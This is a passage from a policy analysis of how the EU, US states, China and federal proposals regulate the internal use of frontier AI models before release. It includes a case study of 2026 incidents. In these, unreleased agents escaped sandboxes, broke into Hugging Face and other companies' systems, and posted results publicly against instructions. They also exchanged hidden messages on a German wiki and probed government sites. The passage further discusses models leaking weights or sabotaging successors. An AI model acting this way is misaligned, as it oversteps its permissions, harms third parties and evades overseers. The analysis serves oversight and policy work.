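A company may also give an internal system powers it would never give a customer's chatbot. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give the examples of reading private code, changing experimental code and starting training runs. If a model with these powers escaped human control, it could copy itself, leak its own weights or corrupt the training of its successors. That corruption could spread from one generation of models to the next, and Delaney and colleagues warn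 that the company might not notice.

Companies use their models to build better models, and progress could become too fast for human supervisors to follow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own estimate that Mythos Preview made the company's staff four times as productive on average. Faster individual work does not necessarily speed up research by the same factor. But a company that believed the estimate would have a reason to keep the model from its rivals by not releasing it, and none of the rules that begin at release would then apply.

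### How long staff have a model before outsiders

Developers seldom publish the dates when internal use begins, so there is little evidence on how long they use models internally before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. An early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it on 7 April. For GPT-5, the only public figure is how long METR had access, which was three or four weeks depending on the account. OpenAI's staff may have had the model longer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several snapshots that staff increasingly used during late training, but gives no dates.

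In a broader estimate from May 2026, METR reported that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to Matteo Pistillo's legal analysis, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. This lead in capability doesn't directly measure how long models are used internally, but it does suggest that the example model's 78 days inside the company would be fairly ordinary in 2026. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has shortened since GPT-4, and the few known cases support this, but a company can still keep its best model internal indefinitely.

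### China: no duty without a public service

Article 2 of China's Interim Measures excludes organisations that do not serve the public, regardless of compute or capability. On the natural reading, a company that runs a public chat service on one model and keeps a stronger one for its researchers would have to file only for the service.

If the company later releases the stronger model to the public, none of the scored tests covers what staff did with it beforehand. This fits rules that mainly control what the public reads and writes. But the Measures give the authorities no routine information about a model that could help its own developers do serious harm.

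### The EU: a model that will be released, and one that will not

In the EU, the Code of Practice covers a model's internal use before release if the developer intends to release it. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, so the requirement that a company find a model's risks acceptable applies from the first day its staff work with it. The Code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and requires protection against insider threats and against models that try to copy themselves elsewhere or commit sabotage.

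A signatory must describe in its Model Report how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due only at release, so officials may not see this description until months after the use began.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* states that the Code does not cover internally deployed models, because the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. METR's (2026) compliance guide likewise describes the safety duties as binding companies whose large model "is or will be deployed in the EU". The Act's text gives this view solid support. Article 2 applies the Act to general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then.

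*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out a route to the opposite conclusion:

1. The Act covers an AI system that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union". A system is a model combined with other components, such as an interface and tools.
2. A model is of little use to a company's researchers until engineers connect it to code, computers and data, which makes it part of a system.
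3. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, treats a developer's own model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

On this reading, the duties apply to the model no later than the day staff start using the system. Kwon and Casper accept the same reasoning, but they cite Pistillo's work for it and thank him for his comments, so their agreement adds little independent support.

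The argument has two weak points. First, it depends heavily on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one, and Article 2 mentions "putting into service" only for systems, not models. Second, the same recital exempts a developer's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

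Many cases could depend on the word "essential." A model that only tidies up meeting notes would be exempt, but it is much harder to call a model inessential when it writes most of the code for the company's next commercial product. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, also list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

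Article 2(6) of the Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so a developer might argue that its internal research use is exempt. But recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately, and a model used for it comes under the Act once it is in service. The Act does not define either kind of research.

Pistillo borrows a test for scientific research from the EU's chemicals law, based on scale and purpose. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. Applied to AI, the test would exempt a small model that researchers train to reproduce a particular fault in the laboratory, but not a model that improves the company's training methods. Pistillo admits the comparison is limited, because the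 Large Hadron Collider is both scientific and very large. A frontier model would rarely qualify anyway, since developers seldom build one for a single purpose.

The Act's geographic reach is also uncertain. Because the Act refers to use in the EU, a company might try to avoid it by limiting an internal model to its American staff. But Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so sending a research result to colleagues in a Paris office might be enough to bring the model under the Act.

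These doubts extend to the notice that Article 52 requires, which can fall due before training ends. A developer that planned only internal use could argue that it had no general-purpose model in the Act's sense and owed no notice, and the AI Office might then not know that the model existed. Kwon and Casper point out that for a purely internal model, officials would receive mainly the company's framework, a high-level description of its procedures, without the detailed results in a Model Report. Officials would still receive incident reports, because the Code requires them throughout a model's life.

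Pistillo's reading seems better for a model that does a large share of a company's commercial engineering, because otherwise the Act would cover weaker internal systems but not the strongest. However, he calls this an open question, and no court has decided it. A company that disagrees in good faith could use such a model internally for years before anyone challenged its interpretation.

### California: summaries the public cannot read

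The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing. The requirement doesn't apply to smaller developers, even if they use equally capable models internally.

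The developer's published framework must also explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must describe how the company reviews safeguards, both before releasing a model and when deciding to use one "extensively internally".

The law does not define "extensively". Suppose 50 researchers get the example model on 15 June 2027 and 2,000 employees get it on 15 July. The company could decide that extensive use started in July and hold its review then, although the 50 researchers might be the people with access to the training code. Kwon and Casper note that the term could refer to how long the model is used, how much it is used, how closely it is connected to other systems or how much the company relies on its output. A company can define the term in its framework, and readers could then hold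 it to that definition.

The summary rule requires a company to summarise "any" assessment it makes, but does not specify how many it must make or which models they must cover. A company whose framework provided for one assessment a year would have little to report in the other three quarters. The company also decides what to include in the summary, and it does not have to send the underlying test data.

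The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the office some protection. But a summary can be true and still omit the most worrying result, and the office has no legal procedure for checking the summary.

The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. The AI law lets the office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' reports to other officials, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether the Attorney General, who enforces the law, would ordinarily see them.

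An earlier version of the bill required public disclosure about internal use, but lawmakers removed that requirement in September 2025. Outsiders such as the Midas Project have been the ones to compare companies' promises with their conduct. Without that disclosure, they cannot do so for internal use, because the public has the framework but no results.

Some of the material could reasonably be kept secret, because a detailed account of how a company monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee. But the legislature could have let companies publish the summaries with sensitive passages removed, as it did for transparency reports.

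### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use, including the summaries every three months and the undefined word "extensively". It is stronger in one respect because it also creates a register of large developers. According to Kwon and Casper, a large developer must file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. The register can therefore include a company that never releases a model, but it does not show which internal models the company has or what they can do.

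New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also lacks California's protections for employees who report problems, a serious omission for internal models because employees may be the only people who know what happened. But developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois differs mainly in requiring annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors check a company's promises about internal use as part of its framework, they could provide the outside verification that the California and New York summaries lack.

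### Federal law

No federal statute requires an assessment before internal use. The June 2026 executive order provides for 30 days of voluntary access before a model is released to outside partners, so a developer that plans no release has no reason to offer that access.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, whether or not they had released the model. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer could refuse to cooperate over a purely internal model without facing that sanction. Officials would also have to know that the model existed before they could request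 information about it.

### The example model from 15 June 2027

The developer's staff start using the example model on 15 June 2027, when all the state and EU rules that apply to it are in force.

| Rules | Duty when internal use starts | Later duty |
|---|---|---|
| China | None | Filing and security assessment before a public service opens |
| EU Code, release planned | The company must have found the risks acceptable | Model Report, including a description of internal use, by 1 September |
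| EU AI Act, no release planned | Disputed | Disputed |
| California | Review of risks and safeguards, if the company counts the use as extensive | Confidential summary every three months or on the company's schedule |
| New York | As in California, if anyone develops or uses the model partly in the state | Confidential summary to the state |
| Federal order | None | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before outside partners get the model |

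In California, the model's whole internal period could fall between two summaries. If the developer sent its last summary on 14 June, the next would be due on 14 September, 13 days after the public launch. If it sent the last one on 31 March, the next would be due on 30 June, when staff had used the model for only 15 days. A company can therefore comply fully without telling the state about internal risks until after customers have the model. A rule that required a summary when a much more capable model enters internal use would avoid this.

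### Proposals to assess a model before staff use it

The vetoed SB 1047 and the draft SAFE AI Act both provide for an assessment before internal use. Most researchers who have written about internal use ask for less.

Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write a risk report whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why the use is safe. The report would cover the risks that the model misbehaves on its own and that an insider misuses it. For each risk, the company would examine means, motive and opportunity. For the model, it would measure means with tests of coding and research skill, and look for evidence of motive by putting the model in situations that tempt it to misbehave. Opportunity would depend on the model's permissions and how closely people monitor it.

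The method's advantage is that harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks one of them. A very capable model with no access to training code, for example, has the means but little opportunity to corrupt its successor. The argument from motive is the weakest of the three, because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

The guide is meant to let one report satisfy California, New York and the EU. Its recommendations go beyond the legal minimum in several respects, but no authority has to approve the report before staff start using the model. They would leave the decision to the company, as the EU Code does, but set a date for justifying it.

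Acharya and Delaney want the US government to evaluate internal systems more often and share intelligence about attackers to help companies defend them. Charnock and colleagues focus on what companies could report, such as how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. They would include models already on sale when a company uses them for sensitive internal work. This makes sense because a public model can be more dangerous inside the company if it has access to the training code.

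Kwon and Casper set out several options without choosing among them. Regulators could require continuous logs of changes to internal systems, inspect companies, or demand the test data behind the summaries. They could also bar a company from releasing anything until it complies with the rules on internal use. That penalty would be powerful against a company with products to sell but would not affect one that never plans a release.

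### Secrecy, cost and vague triggers

Companies' most obvious objection is that reports on internal models would reveal trade secrets. Rivals could learn that a new training run had finished or which parts of the research the model now does. They might speed up their own work if they learned that a company had moved much of its compute to internal use. Publishing details of the safeguards could also weaken security, because it would help a malicious employee or a model evade them.

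Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish short summaries, delay sensitive details and give the rest to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. Some evidence suggests that confidential access can work. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But Anthropic invited this test, and a company with something to hide would be less likely to do so. That is the main reason to make some outside access compulsory. Regulators would also need secure systems and expert staff, or the same thieves would target their files.

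The second objection is that the tests most relevant to AI research are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but reply that developers already run such tests for public releases. They suggest repeating the tests only after major updates or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Delaney and colleagues would generally limit the reporting to a company's most capable or riskiest internal model.

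These replies address concerns about money better than concerns about time. If the developer of the example model had to complete the EU Code's 20 business days of testing before staff could use the model, testing that started on 1 June 2027, the day after the main run, would end on 28 June, ignoring holidays. Internal use would start on 29 June, 14 days later than planned, leaving staff 64 days with the model before release instead of 78. The testers would also examine the model before most of its further training. A shorter check in June, followed by a full assessment before the company connected the model to sensitive systems, would take less time and produce better evidence.

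The third objection is that nobody can say exactly when internal use begins. Developers test a model by using it, and a tool can move gradually from experiments to routine work without a launch date. A strict rule could therefore burden ordinary research, while a loose one would let a company call everything an experiment.

Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of trigger that avoid the label. One depends on how the company uses the model, such as whether it relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with fewer safeguards. This kind of trigger follows the risk more closely, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. The other is a mechanical limit, such as the total compute used to run the model. A limit like this is easier to check but can misjudge the risk, because a thousand employees summarising emails may use far more compute than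 one agent editing the training code.

A law could combine the two triggers by requiring an assessment when a model first gets permission to change training code or read model weights, or when the compute used to run it passes a fixed limit, whichever comes first. Companies with good security already record such permissions, so the date would be fairly easy to prove. The compute limit would cover wide use by staff that involves no special permissions. Neither trigger would catch a single employee who misuses a helpful-only version in its first week, so companies would have to restrict access to that version from the first day.

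## Harm from unreleased models in 2026 and who was told when

In the spring and summer of 2026, models that companies were still training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. These cases make it possible to check what an authority would have learned under each timing rule, and when. Most involved agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision. Their developers had usually placed them in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep a model off the internet.

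### What happened

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel. The model spent an hour getting around the sandbox's restrictions and posted them on a public website, following the instructions for the contest it was working on. OpenAI paused the model, built new tests from such failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. By 20 July, the model had been back in use for several weeks.

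The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May and June the company began further training of several research models it did not intend to release. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents in an internal system, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what those signs meant. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests.

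Starting on 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to one of those tests. An internal model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol caused most of the damage. Agents running Sol itself, which had been publicly available since 9 July, also copied private test data into a public dataset.

Anthropic began reviewing its own records two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers, and an unreleased research model broke into another company's application. Anthropic does not date each run, so it is unclear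 whether Mythos 5 published the software before or after its release to selected partners on 9 June.

Outsiders discovered two further cases involving OpenAI's agents. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents used a little-visited German wiki to exchange messages. Researchers counted 14,666 changes by 3,103 agents (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, 2026). In May, other agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. The researchers who found this say the agents looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says it could not confirm this (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

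Government systems were affected too. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions access to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, among the cases it tracks. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites" that OpenAI had disclosed the probing of government sites only that month.

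### Who learned of it, and when

All dates below are in 2026. The last two columns show the days from the event to the company's discovery of it, and from that discovery to public disclosure.

| Incident | Event | Company found out | Authority told | Public told | Days to discovery | Further days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not published | Not published | None named | 20 July | Unknown | Unknown |
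| Hugging Face attack | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | EU, by 23 July | 21 July | 9 | 1 |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 24 July | None named | 30 July | At least 85 for the earliest | 6 |
| German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Weeks before 5 September | EU, by 7 September, but accounts conflict | 5 September | Unknown | Weeks |
| RubyGems | May | Not published | No formal EU report by 18 September | 11 September | Unknown | Unknown |

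Hugging Face was the first to raise the alarm about the attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement and then disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Three days later, a security alert at OpenAI led the company to its own agents. Anthropic notified all three of its victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing.

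Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites confirmation from a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, and ABC Color gives the same account. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. ABC Color quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which could refer to the earlier report on Hugging Face. He would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was prompt.

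### Deadlines and what sets them off

The EU Code of Practice and the state laws set deadlines for reporting an incident once a company knows about it. Suppose staff at the example model's developer discover an incident on 28 June 2027, 13 days after they start using the model.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | Report due in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 30 June |
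| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 3 July |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | 8 July |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 13 July |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | 13 July |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 29 June |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | 1 July |

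None of these deadlines starts when the event happens, so a company that overlooks a breach for three months misses no deadline in that time.

In California, the definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the reporting deadline. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists four categories of incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from loss of control of the model. A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. The committee notes that late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

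The fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not cover deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion may not cover the agents' secret messages to each other, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not mean to provoke the messages. But the state would still have to show both deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and no injury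 or billion-dollar loss has come to light.

OpenAI's paused model is a weaker case under the fourth category. It evaded an automated security check but openly reported what it was doing to its user, so it is doubtful that its behavior was deceptive. Anthropic's breaches caused no reported injury either, and its models mostly treated their environment as a simulation. New York's 72-hour rule did not apply to any of these events because the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

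The EU's definitions fit better, because the break-in at Hugging Face is plainly a cybersecurity breach. The five-day period began with OpenAI's discovery on 20 July and ended on 25 July. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* shows that the Commission had OpenAI's notification by 23 July. The same period for Anthropic's breaches would have ended on 29 July. Anthropic's post of 30 July mentions notifying the victims and its testing partner but not any authority, though the company may have told officials privately.

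Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper for the think tank CEP, argues that this exemption covers the test and that the reporting duty depends on access to the market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

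The Hugging Face breach probably had to be reported because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, notes that Sol was already a released product in Europe, so its developer had reporting duties. A breach by an unreleased model alone, such as Anthropic's third, is harder to classify, and a company could argue in good faith that it had no duty to report it to the AI Office.

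The wiki case is different because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies, as The Next Web observes. Yet an authority would want to know about early signs like thousands of agents exchanging messages where their developer could not see them. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's conduct that the company interprets "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The Act's wording allows this, and companies risk little by reporting less while the meaning is unsettled. However, the Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

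Data protection law offers a partial substitute. HSF Kramer (2026) explains that a personal data breach in the UK or EU must be reported even when no human carried out the attack. But the report goes to a privacy regulator, covers the exposed data, and may contain almost nothing about the model.

### Which duty would have warned an authority earlier

The table shows how each main duty would have applied to the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face if all the duties had been in force and OpenAI had complied.

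| Duty | When it would have applied | What an authority would have known by 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Never, as OpenAI planned no release | Nothing |
| Notice in the EU | Around the start of training, if the Act covers a model that will not be released | That another large model existed |
| Lifecycle assessment under the EU Code | At the company's trigger points during training | Probably nothing, as the results go to officials at release |
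| California's quarterly summary | On the company's schedule, perhaps at the end of June | Whatever risks the company had assessed |
| Same-day report | Never | Nothing |

Approval before launch would have helped little even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released. American officials had spent part of the previous month examining the model and OpenAI's safeguards. Sol agents still took part in the attack within days of the launch, because OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to measure their capabilities. A review of the product sold to customers does not cover the developer's own experiments with a less restricted version.

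The lifecycle assessment had the best chance of catching the problem, because it was the only one of the five duties that required tests while the behaviour was developing. When OpenAI later searched the records of one training run, it found that agents had tried to probe their surroundings and communicate without permission more often as the run went on. A check in June could have picked up that rise. However, OpenAI tuned its monitoring software with hindsight, so the same check might have missed the rise at the time. The AI Office would also have depended on OpenAI to pass the finding on, because the Code does not separately require companies to submit the results of its lighter tests.

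A quarterly summary written at the end of June would probably have missed it too, because the team that saw the message board in late May had still not made its significance clear to OpenAI's leaders by 5 July.

A sixth duty, which none of the laws clearly contains, would have worked better. It would require a company to report any case in which a model reaches the internet or another company's systems without permission, whether or not harm follows. OpenAI's team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. Counting from 31 May, the latest date that fits, the report would have been due by 3 June under New York's 72-hour limit, 5 June under the Code's five-day limit and 15 June under California's 15-day limit. The attack began on 11 July, 26 days after the last of these deadlines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed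 several such signs.

Early reports of this kind would be numerous, and most would be about harmless tricks. A small staff of officials might overlook the serious one, as OpenAI did. Requiring a report only when a model has reached something such as the open internet or an administrator's account would reduce the number without waiting for someone to be harmed.

Even that duty would not have helped with Anthropic's breaches, because nobody at the company knew about them. Anthropic found all three within two days of starting to look, which suggests the missing rule was a duty to check the records of risky tests soon after they end. Spot checks would not be enough, because the six runs were about one in 23,500, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

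OpenAI's public statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look. A confidential report to an authority would not have had this effect unless officials had warned other developers. California exempts critical incident reports from its public records law and need only publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027. Details that help an attacker should stay secret, but a short alert to other laboratories after an earlier escape could have helped Anthropic discover its April breach much sooner.

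### Tests that caused the harm

In the Hugging Face attack and in Anthropic's breaches, the developers were measuring dangerous capabilities when the harm occurred. Laws that require earlier or more frequent assessments would also lead to more such tests. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley, asked what the risks are if developers have no other way to run these tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

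Testers switch off safeguards for such tests, as the EU Code also calls for where appropriate, which leaves the sandbox as the last barrier. In these cases the sandbox failed for different reasons. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in it. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, although the models had been told they had none.

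The tasks made matters worse at OpenAI. The hacking test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not succeed and had no accepted way to give up tried riskier methods. Many already had an answer but wrongly believed that the scoring software would reject it, so the later break-ins did not improve their scores.

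Anthropic's models differed in how they reacted to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself otherwise, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and the models also faced different targets. If later training does improve this behaviour, a test required midway through training would use a version that has had less of that training.

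Government testers face the same hazard. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which testers had deliberately given it access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). Swissinfo reports that in July the European Commission was still negotiating how to test an Anthropic model without putting the EU's essential infrastructure at risk. Moving a test from the company to an agency therefore changes who is responsible for the sandbox, but does not remove the need for a secure one.

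Anthropic concludes that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in. It and OpenAI describe ordinary precautions: checking every route to the internet before a test starts, monitoring the records while it runs, telling the model which systems it may touch, and isolating sandboxes more fully. A law that requires an earlier assessment could also require developers to take these steps and to stop a test when a model contacts an outside system. However, a completely isolated test may miss what a model would do with internet access. One compromise is to run the most realistic tests last, after the model has passed the isolated ones.

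### Proposals for a check during training

After the incidents, OpenAI isolated the internal model's weights, delayed its largest training runs and promised stricter requirements throughout a model's life. In September it called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The proposal would move the decisive assessment from release to training, when the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack appeared.

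The usefulness of a safety case depends on when it is due. The internal model's misconduct grew during reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of further training, which starts after 31 May 2027 for the example model. A safety case due at the EU compute threshold on 10 March would come almost three months too early to cover agents that look for ways out. Safety cases due in mid-June, before internal use begins, and in July would fall in the right period. They would also have to cover any training that the developer calls research, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that misbehaved.

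A safety case that the developer both writes and judges has the same weakness as the release conditions that companies apply to themselves. In a safety case written in May 2026, OpenAI would probably have said that its sandboxes kept agents off the internet, and its leaders would have believed it. An outside reader with access to the training records might have asked for proof. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026, in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development", that Anthropic had committed to embedded outside evaluators and that Altman had promised to match this. Such evaluators could check a safety case during training if the company lets them see unreleased models and unflattering records.

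Pausing training for every safety case would leave expensive computers idle, which companies may object to. The checks can instead run on a saved copy of the model while training continues, and training would stop only if the copy fails. Such a rule would also not bind foreign rivals, which is why several of the September proposals involve coordination between companies or governments.

Legislators are addressing the reporting gap first. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI law the company had opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by models more quickly and disclosed further cases of misbehaviour. In Europe, lawmakers and legal experts are discussing whether the AI Act should cover models still being tested, MLex reports.

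The AI Office is using its existing powers to press OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny, citing a Euronews report of 14 October, writes that the office asked both companies for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in this case. If either company refuses to answer questions about a model it never released, a court could get its first chance to decide whether the Act's duties begin before release.
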